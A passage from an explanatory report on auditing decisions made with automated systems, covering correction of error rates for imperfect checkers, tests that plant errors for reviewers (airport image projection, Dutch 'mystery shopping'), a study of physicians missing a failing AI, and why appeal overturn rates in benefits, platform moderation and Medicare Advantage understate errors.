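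A bank that can't afford any of these can still check whether each refusal followed its lending policy. It should report the result as a rate of compliance with the policy, because it can follow the policy and still turn away someone who would have repaid.

### Correcting for the checkers' own mistakes

Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose they examine 10,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong, and that they catch 80% of the wrong decisions but also mark 5% of the right ones as wrong.

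| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Number the checkers fault | 400 | 475 | 875 |

The checkers report an error rate of 8.75% instead of the true 5%, and 475 of the 875 decisions they fault, or 54%, were right. Right decisions are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 80% of the wrong ones. An office that reversed every faulted decision would create 475 errors to fix 400.

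If the office knows how often its checkers go wrong, it can correct the reported rate. Let s be the share of wrong decisions that checkers fault, g the share of right decisions that they fault, and r the true error rate. Then:

reported rate = s·r + g·(1 − r)

Solving this for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

r = (reported rate − g) / (s − g)

In the example, (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) gives the true 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula using the medical terms "sensitivity" for s and "specificity" for 1 − g. Sensitivity here is a proportion, unlike the d′ used earlier for reviewers.

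To estimate s and g, the office needs some files whose right answer it already knows, for example because a panel has settled them using all the evidence. Errors in these estimates make the corrected rate less certain, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. The formula was written for AI models that grade other models' answers, but it applies equally to human checkers. If the checkers examine 1,000 sampled files and the office has tested them on 100 wrong and 100 right decisions, the corrected 5% has a margin of error of about 5.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be between zero and nearly 11%.

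Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find the best mix of test files. Here the best mix would be about 20 wrong decisions and 180 right ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from g. This mix reduces the margin to 4.8 points, which is still poor.

It would probably be better to have someone recheck every faulted file, and a sample of 1,000 would have only about 88 of them. If the recheck removed all the false faults and kept the true ones, the reported rate would fall to 4%, and the office could divide that by 0.8 to get 5%. If the office had tested the checkers on 50 decisions known to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points.

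The correction matters most when errors are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the other pairs. Correcting for those error rates lowers a reported rate of 6% to about 3.3% but hardly changes a reported rate of 20%.

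*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − g is close to zero, which happens when checkers fault right decisions nearly as often as wrong ones. It can also be unreliable when there are too few test files. In the study of recommendation systems, one estimate of the judge's accuracy rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

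A checker who finds no errors may have missed them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor agents handling transactions, estimates that its judge recognised only about a fifth of the known error patterns. The paper concludes that, without separate human data, a reported error rate of 0% from such a judge does not limit how high the true rate could be.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased under some differences between the test files and the sample, so the office may choose its own mix of right and wrong test files. Prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for combining AI and human checks, can go wrong under those differences. But the Rogan–Gladen correction requires the checkers to be as accurate on the sample as they were in the test, and their accuracy often depends on the material. The judge in the recommendation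 study was wrong about 2.3% of films and 21.8% of Amazon products. An office whose checkers find disability claims harder than housing claims should estimate s and g separately for each.

Correcting the overall rate does not correct the individual verdicts. The same judge made 24 mistakes, but eight went one way and 16 the other, so they partly cancelled out and changed the overall rate by only four percentage points.

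### Quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

One agency's programme made it possible to test whether re-examining decisions leads to better ones, although people made all the decisions, without AI. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans whom the US Department of Veterans Affairs has refused benefits, mostly for disability. A veteran who loses there can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court can reverse the Board's decision but far more often remands it (sends it back for the Board to reconsider).

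*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. A team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft. Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in the review. If the review had removed many errors, a smaller share of reviewed than unreviewed decisions should have ended in an appeal or a remand. The researchers found no appreciable effect on either.

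One reason is that the attorneys applied a much more lenient standard than the court. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had marked error-free, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them. If checkers caught only a sixth of errors and never faulted a correct decision, a reported error rate of 6% would mean a true rate of 36%. The Board's true rate is unknown because the one-sixth figure covers only one kind of defect.

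The other reason is that the Board used the reviews to report its accuracy to Congress and the public. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), it had told them for over a decade that its decisions were between 91% and 95% accurate. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered that figure. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because reporting high accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, go further and argue that the Board used the programme to placate Congress. David Ames had been in charge of the review office.

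The Board disputes that remands show poor decisions. At a November 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the Board's vice chairman testified that over 92% of the Board's decisions go unappealed. He said that when the court's judges rule on the merits, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse one or two dozen. Lawyers for the two sides settle most of the other appeals by agreeing to a remand, usually for a fuller explanation.

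This is a good reason not to read "three-quarters sent back" as "three-quarters wrong", especially since veterans choose which decisions to appeal. But GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's audit office, notes that such agreements generally acknowledge a factual or legal error or a need for more information. The objection also does little to explain the random comparison, because the court treated reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike. The remaining disagreement is about the standard. The Board's defence is mainly about whether veterans got the right result, while the court also requires adequate reasons.

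By 2022 the Board had a more formal procedure, in which attorneys used checklists and looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". An error counted only if a majority of the attorneys and their chief agreed. They faulted 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals system, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%, while the court was still remanding all or part of more than 80% of the cases that reached it. Because the group discussed only errors that an attorney had already spotted, its vote could remove mistaken findings of error but not add errors that had been missed.

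GAO also found that the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors in their drafts. GAO reports that the Board began asking judges in December 2024 whether they would make the corrections. The Board rejected a recommendation to study how consistently its judges decide cases, saying that judges must be independent. It therefore does not know how much a veteran's result depends on which judge hears the case.

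## Testing reviewers with planted errors

Measuring the detection rate with a random sample takes even more checking when the system is rarely wrong. If it is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a sample of 1,000 would include about five wrong outputs, too few to judge reviewers by. Checkers would have to examine about 8,000 cases to find 40.

An office can get those 40 errors with much less work by planting them, which means putting deliberately wrong outputs among real work to see whether reviewers notice. The office already knows the right answers, so nobody has to search thousands of files for mistakes.

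### Estimating how many real errors reviewers missed

Suppose an office plants 40 errors over three months and reviewers catch 30. Their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. Over the same period, reviewers also caught 90 of the system's real errors. If they catch real errors as often as planted ones, those 90 are 75% of the total:

real errors = real errors caught / detection rate = 90 / 0.75 = 120

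Reviewers therefore missed about 30. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of tagged fish they catch again. With only 40 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The interval for the total runs from about 105 to 150 real errors, so reviewers missed between about 15 and 60. The estimate also requires a checker to have confirmed that the 90 overrides were right.

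The estimate depends heavily on the planted errors being as hard to see as the real ones. If reviewers catch 75% of the planted errors and find 90 real ones, the estimate is that they missed 30 real errors. But if they caught only half of the real errors, they missed 90. It helps to calculate the estimate separately for each kind of error.

| | Wages in the wrong month | Another person's record | Total |
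|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Planted errors caught | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 30 (75%) |
| Real errors caught | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Estimated real errors | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Estimated real errors missed | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The estimate of missed errors rises from 30 to 40, and nearly all of these errors involve another person's record. But 20 planted errors of each kind are too few to estimate detection rates precisely. The 60% rate in the second column has a confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. The office would need to plant about 288 errors to estimate a detection rate of 75% to within five percentage points.

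Planted errors cannot measure the false override rate. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch all 40 planted errors, so the office still has to check whether overrides were right.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it was there. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are even rarer in some real screening jobs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

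This "low-prevalence effect" has several possible explanations. People who rarely find anything may give up each search sooner, or want stronger evidence before deciding that something is a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to attention drifting from the task, based on tests of 60 members of the public.

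This effect makes an earlier calculation look optimistic, because the calculation used a 70% catch rate for Team A even after a better system cut errors from 500 to 50. If rarer errors had lowered the rate to 50%, the team would have left about 77 wrong decisions instead of 67. Most of the experiments used pictures, though, so the effect could be larger or smaller for people who read benefit files.

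The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a similar benefit by scattering the extra targets through the task. They asked students to look for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. For some students, they mixed in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each answer. These students missed fewer Ts in the ordinary trials, without a significant increase in false alarms. Later experiments showed that the benefit was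 mainly for targets resembling the planted ones. It seemed to come from targets appearing more common, not from the feedback.

Planted errors can therefore improve reviewers' work, but they can also make the measured detection rate higher than the rate in weeks without tests. In the letter experiment, the extra trials raised the share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. An office that adds 40 errors to 10,000 cases containing 120 real ones raises the error rate only from 1.2% to 1.6%, which probably makes little difference by itself. But reviewers who know they are being tested may try harder, however few errors are planted. Planting errors at a low, steady rate all year is better than holding an annual test week, because it measures detection under reviewers' normal working conditions.

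### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airports have tested staff this way for years. Threat Image Projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the fake image, since the bag could also contain a real threat. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

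In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained a fake item. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more fake items also did better in the covert tests. When a screener's hit rate was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher.

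However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fake ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones. If planted errors in a benefit office are also easier to spot than real ones, the 30 missed errors in the first example are a minimum. The office could still use planted errors to compare teams, or to see whether a team was getting better or worse.

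One problem with planted items is that they can look fake. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which airport screeners thought that about a third of the TIP images had visible flaws and looked unrealistic. Repeating the images can also make scores harder to interpret. The average hit rate rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguished good screeners from very good ones. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year.

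The feedback can also mislead screeners. If nearly every threat a screener has seen was a fake, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake item. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason airports should keep running covert tests with real objects.

### Mystery shopping in an office

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft for public consultation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, proposes a similar test for decisions about people. It calls the test "mystery shopping", after the practice of sending someone into a shop posing as a customer to check the service. The organisation repeatedly introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers disagree with them. The draft also suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm.

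*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of consultation responses, reports that some respondents wanted additional measures against routine approval, such as control questions. The authority's final guidance, published on 23 July 2025, calls for continuous monitoring using measures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

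The March draft leaves the design of the test to the organisation. The most realistic planted errors come from the office's own past mistakes. Staff can copy a case in which a checker found an error, change the identifying details, and put the copy in the queue with the same wrong output. The set should include wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, and subtle errors as well as obvious ones. The letter experiment suggests that if every planted error involves wages in the wrong month, reviewers will get better at finding that error but not much better at finding others.

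The office should also plant correct outputs that look odd, such as a refusal for someone with an unusual work history. Reviewers who override these are reacting to anything unusual rather than spotting errors. Some airport systems similarly show screeners complete stored images of harmless bags, which makes it possible to count false alarms.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. Someone outside the team should choose the times at random and keep the only list of test cases. The tests should also cover the whole working day, because an office that plants errors only first thing in the morning could overestimate how well its reviewers catch them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security, cites a study in which airport screeners' detection of TIP images declined after ten minutes when the workload was high.

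Reviewers may still learn to recognise test cases, for example because invented applicants have no earlier correspondence on file. The office can check for this by reusing some cases. If reviewers catch 65% of errors in new test cases but 90% in reused ones, they are probably recognising the reused cases, and only the results from the new ones are useful.

### Keeping test cases from doing harm

A reviewer who misses a planted error approves a wrong decision, so the office needs a block that stops the decision before it reaches the payment system or the post room. The block should rely on a mark on the case that reviewers cannot see. Before testing reviewers, the office should run a few test cases through to the end to check that no letter goes out and no money moves. It should also keep test cases out of its official statistics and any data it uses to train the system.

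Invented applicants are safer because no real person is waiting for the result. If the office changes the output in a real person's case, it must restore the correct output immediately after the test and have someone decide the case properly, just as airport screeners examine the bag again. The test should not delay the person's decision.

Tests with planted errors are also difficult to run because good reviewers may check information outside the file. An official who doubts the wage record might phone the employer, who has never heard of the invented applicant. The office can list a phone number in the file that the test organiser answers, or end the test at that point and count the error as caught.

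### What a missed planted error proves

A reviewer who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without seeing it, so a test also needs cases where the output is hidden. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden from them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the AI's advice caused any of the 29 errors.

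An office can make the same comparison by giving each test case to some reviewers with the wrong output and to others with no output. If both groups make the mistake equally often, the case is probably just difficult, and reviewers need better information or training. If only those who saw the output make the mistake, they are relying on the system too much.

After each test, the office should show the reviewer what the error was and which document revealed it. Seeing only how their decisions turned out may not be enough for people to learn from them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that all the patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this. The office could wait until the end of the day to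 give feedback, so that one test does not put reviewers on alert for the next.

Results for individual reviewers are much less reliable than results for a team. Suppose each of 25 reviewers has a true detection rate of 75% and faces ten planted errors. By chance alone, about two of them will catch five or fewer, and a manager could easily mistake them for the weakest members of the team.

Buser and colleagues calculated that comparing screeners fairly took an average of 214 tests per screener in half a year. With that many tests, 80% of the variation in scores would reflect real differences between screeners. They strongly recommend at least this level of reliability before a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory training. At the airport's test rate of 2.9%, a benefit official would have to decide roughly 7,400 cases to face 214 planted errors. At 20 cases a day, that would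 take more than a year and a half.

Most offices should therefore report results by team and use individual results only for private feedback. The Dutch authority's draft recommends that organisations check reviewers' work without punishing mistakes, partly because reviewers who fear monitoring may be less willing to question the algorithm.

### Physicians and a failing AI

The tests described so far plant occasional errors in the output of a system that otherwise works normally. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that planted more and more errors to see whether physicians would notice that an AI system was failing. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that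 the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact, the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. The researchers expected answering first to help participants reject wrong advice.

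In the first ten cases, participants were right 81% of the time, less often than the AI, so they must have rejected at least 9% of its right answers. The AI's advice was wrong in all of the last ten cases. Participants were right in 58% of them, which was also the rate at which they detected its errors.

Judging first did not help. In the last ten cases, participants who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time, while those who judged first were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their answers before seeing the advice were still about as accurate as at the start of the experiment, but every time they switched to the AI's answer in those ten cases, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

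The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell during the experiment, although those answers did not get worse. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system.

Other research is more favourable to judging first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The order may matter only in some tasks. Even where judging first does not improve decisions, it gives the office a baseline.

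The experiment is a poor guide to how often physicians miss AI errors in hospitals. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and the participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. They also all completed the four stages in the same order, and the mismatched pictures may have contributed to the poor results at the end.

Still, it gives an organisation good reason not to rely on reviewers to notice that a system is getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect this because they can monitor results across many patients. An office can also run the same 200 cases with known answers through the system every month, without involving reviewers. If the system gets 190 right in March and 164 in April, something has gone wrong with it.

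## Learning from the complaints and appeals of affected people

An office can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. It learns about others when the people affected object to a decision, often because they have information that the office never had.

### What affected people know that the log omits

In the income-support example, every document in the office may repeat the employer's mistake. A checker who compares the refusal with the log will then find that they match, but the man knows that the figure is wrong.

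Affected people also know about circumstances that nobody asked about. The Polish profiling questionnaire had no answer option for homelessness, and a benefit form may have no space for a second employer or a sick child. The log therefore doesn't distinguish these applicants from others.

The office's record of a case usually ends with the letter, so it doesn't show whether the man then borrows at high interest, falls behind with his rent or never applies for anything again. If the office counts a wrongful refusal as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, that number is a judgement, and accounts of what happened to refused applicants would give it a better basis.

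Applicants can misunderstand the rules or misremember dates, and they have an interest in the result. The office should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to check a case, and count an error only once a checker has confirmed it.

### Appeals compared with other channels

An appeal is a formal request to reconsider a decision, and is the channel most likely to get the affected person a remedy. Other channels reach people who would never appeal, or reveal problems that are not visible in a single case.

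| Channel | What the office learns | Remedy for the person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Whether one decision was wrong, often with new evidence | Yes, if it succeeds | Only people who dispute a result use it |
| Complaint form | Delays, wrong records, forms that do not work | Sometimes a correction, seldom a new decision | Staff may treat it as a matter of customer service |
| Anonymous report | Problems that people are afraid to raise | No, because the office cannot identify the case | Hard to verify |
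| Survey | How common a problem is, including among people who never complained | Only if the office offers to reopen cases | Many people do not reply |
| Panel of affected people | Why letters and questions confuse people, and which harms matter most | No | A dozen members cannot represent everyone |
| User-led audit | Patterns that the office had not thought to test | Not directly | Participants choose themselves |

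Complaints teams can easily miss evidence of wider errors. If a woman writes that the online form would not accept two employers, the team may apologise and close the matter, even though the system has probably miscalculated the income of everyone with two jobs. Staff can find such errors if they record the case number with each complaint and look it up in the decision log.

An anonymous channel is useful both for applicants who fear that complaining will count against them and for reviewers whose managers discourage overrides. The office can give each sender a code that lets them read and answer follow-up questions without giving a name.

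A survey of randomly chosen applicants can reach people who gave up, but the wording of the questions matters. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five ways of explaining an algorithm's decisions. The explanations generally helped people understand the decisions, but people's ratings of fairness depended more on whether the result was favourable. An office would therefore learn more by asking "Was the income figure in your letter correct?" than by asking whether the decision was fair. It can also offer to reopen the case of anyone who answers no.

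### Audits led by users

In a user-led audit, the people subject to a system test it themselves or pool their experiences. In 2020 Twitter users posted photographs suggesting that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. The company ran its own tests, found a modest bias in the same direction, and largely stopped cropping photographs automatically the following year.

Users can also look for problems more systematically. In 2022 Michelle Lam and other researchers, mostly at Stanford University, asked 17 people without technical training to audit software that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person rated a small number of comments, rather than the thousands a thorough audit would require, and a tool predicted how they would rate the rest. The tool then pointed them to topics where they would probably disagree with the software. The participants found problems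 that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention. For example, the software missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

Seventeen people are too few to show how common such errors are, and there is no agreed right answer about whether a comment is toxic. The exercise was useful for finding new things to test. It would be harder to repeat in a benefit office, because applicants cannot run the office's system on examples they choose. The office could give them a test version that accepts invented applications. Alternatively, refused applicants could ask for copies of their own data, as the GDPR allows, and compare them. If 30 out of 200 found wages recorded under the wrong month, they would have good evidence of a fault. They would not know how common it was among all applicants, because people with a grievance are more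 likely to join.

### Where people drop out before an error is heard

Someone who is wrongly refused must get through several steps before anyone reconsiders the case. The table follows 10,000 such people, with invented numbers.

| Step | People who get this far | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 10,000 | – |
| Learn of the decision before the deadline | 9,000 | A text message as well as a letter |
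| Understand the reason well enough to doubt it | 4,500 | The figures used, and where each came from |
| Find out how to appeal | 2,000 | A link and phone number next to the reason |
| Have the time and confidence to appeal | 800 | Short appeals, by phone or through an adviser |

Multiplying the shares at each step (90% × 50% × 44% × 40%) gives about 8%. If everyone learned of the decision in time, appeals would rise only from 800 to about 890. If clearer letters raised the share who understood the reason from half to three-quarters, appeals would rise to 1,200, provided the later shares stayed the same. Those shares might fall somewhat, because the extra people may be less confident than those who understood the old letter.

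People who don't know that a system was involved can still appeal, but they may argue about the wrong thing. The EDPS warns that people do not always know that they are subject to automated decisions. If the man's letter says only that his income is too high, he may write back about his rent. If it says that the office's system used wages of €1,840 for March, as reported by his former employer, he can reply that he stopped work in February and enclose a payslip. The same letter could also show some rightly refused people that the figures are correct, so that they don't make a pointless appeal.

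Badly designed forms can make people give up even when they know what is wrong. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to let users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. In preliminary findings from October 2025, the European Commission found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made reporting so long and demanding that many users abandoned it (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). Users who appealed against a decision could not attach documents, such as proof that a page belonged to them.

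The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced on 30 November 2026 that Meta's promised changes were now legally binding. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Meta has four months to comply, so nobody yet knows how many more users will finish the process.

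Users may also not know that they can take a dispute outside the company. According to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025), Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under the DSA, complained in its first report that platforms made only weak efforts to inform users of their rights. An organisation should not take a lack of complaints as a sign of satisfaction when few people know where to complain, as with New York City's hiring law, which drew two complaints in two years.

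Users' confidence to complain is harder to design for. Meta has committed to removing messages that suggest users consult a lawyer before they report something. Penalties for bad complaints may also deter people. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the platforms' own reports, Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, about 92% of them by YouTube. Suspensions save staff time on junk complaints, but a user with a good case may not know how strictly the platform applies the rule.

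People who do appeal need a fresh review, because running the same system on the same data will usually give the same answer. The person who hears the appeal should not have made the original decision, should have the power to change it, and should read the new evidence before the system's output. Ströbele Romero reports that Meta appears to have automated part of its complaint handling as well as its moderation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the files users attach and what part automation will play.

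### What an overturn rate leaves out

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, is easy to calculate but easily mistaken for an error rate. For example, an office might make 100,000 refusals, of which 10,000 are wrong. If 8% of the people wrongly refused and 3% of those rightly refused appeal, there are 800 justified appeals and 2,700 unjustified ones. An appeal body that made no mistakes would overturn 800 of the 3,500, or 23%, although only 10% of all the refusals were wrong. The other 9,200 people wrongly refused, 92% of the total, do not appeal.

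If w is the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and b the share of rightly refused people who appeal, then with a perfect appeal body:

overturn rate = w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b)

The overturn rate equals the error rate only if people who received wrong decisions and people who received correct ones are equally likely to appeal. The office knows how many appeals it received and how many succeeded, but not how likely each group was to appeal. Offices with very different error rates can therefore have the same appeal statistics.

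| | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 800 (40%) | 800 (8%) | 800 (2%) |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 2,700 (2.8%) | 2,700 (3%) | 2,700 (4.5%) |
| Overturn rate | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Wrongly refused people never heard | 1,200 | 9,200 | 39,200 |

The appeals show that each of these offices has made at least 800 wrong refusals. To estimate how many more there are, an office has to sample the refusals that nobody appealed. In Office 2, a random sample of 500 of these 96,500 refusals would contain about 48 wrong ones, so the office could estimate that between about 6,700 and 11,700 people were wrongly refused and did not appeal.

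A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous. If Office 2's appeal body recognised only half of the wrong refusals that reached it, the rate would fall to 11% even if no decisions had improved. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* that Apple reversed eight decisions from 370 account appeals, or about 2%. Apple may have decided those cases carefully initially, or its appeal process may rarely correct mistakes. Independent checkers could find out by re-examining some of the 362 appeals that failed.

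### Groups that seldom appeal

Appeal statistics can also make the worst-treated group look well treated. Here are Office 2's refusals again, divided between citizens and foreign nationals.

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 6,000 (7.5%) | 4,000 (20%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 720 (12%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (8%) |
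| Rightly refused people who appeal | 2,380 (3.2%) | 320 (2%) | 2,700 (3%) |
| Overturn rate | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Wrongly refused people never heard | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Refusals of foreign nationals are nearly three times as likely to be wrong as refusals of citizens. But foreign nationals have a slightly lower overturn rate and account for only a tenth of successful appeals, so a manager who relied on appeals would look for problems among citizens. Foreign nationals might appeal less because the refusal letter is in a language they read poorly, or because they fear that appealing could threaten their right to stay.

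The office should compare how often each group appeals as well as how often it wins. A low appeal rate might mean that the group's refusals are mostly right, so the office also needs to check a sample of unappealed refusals from each group.

### Why wrongful approvals bring no appeals

People who receive money by mistake have no reason to appeal, so the office cannot learn about wrongful approvals from appeals. If managers judge officials by how often their decisions are overturned on appeal, officials can improve their figures by approving doubtful applications.

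Social media is a partial exception, because other people can see what a platform has wrongly allowed. A benefit award is private, so outsiders seldom have the facts to challenge it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with 52% of platforms' decisions to remove something and 63% of their decisions to leave something up after a complaint.

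### Appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. These insurers often require prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. They use AI to review some requests, but the published appeal figures do not separate those requests from the rest, so the figures are evidence about the insurers' decisions as a whole.

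KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

That makes about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded. We can't apply this 80.7% success rate to all denials, because nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. Even this range assumes that every overturned denial was a mistake and every upheld one was right.

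KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the necessary documents at first. An insurer that denied such a request and approved it when the documents arrived may have followed its rules both times, although the patient still had to wait. Results also varied among insurers. Patients appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS, and overturn rates ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, which may affect what doctors request and how they settle disagreements.

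The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the rates. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates, treating every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld one as right.

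| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Overturned, as a share of all denials | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13–77% |

Appeals overturned 17% of all nursing-facility denials and 13% of the others, a much smaller gap than in the overturn rates for appealed denials alone. Patients appealed twice as large a share of denials for long-term care hospitals, perhaps because those patients are sicker and their care costs more, and a larger share of those appeals failed.

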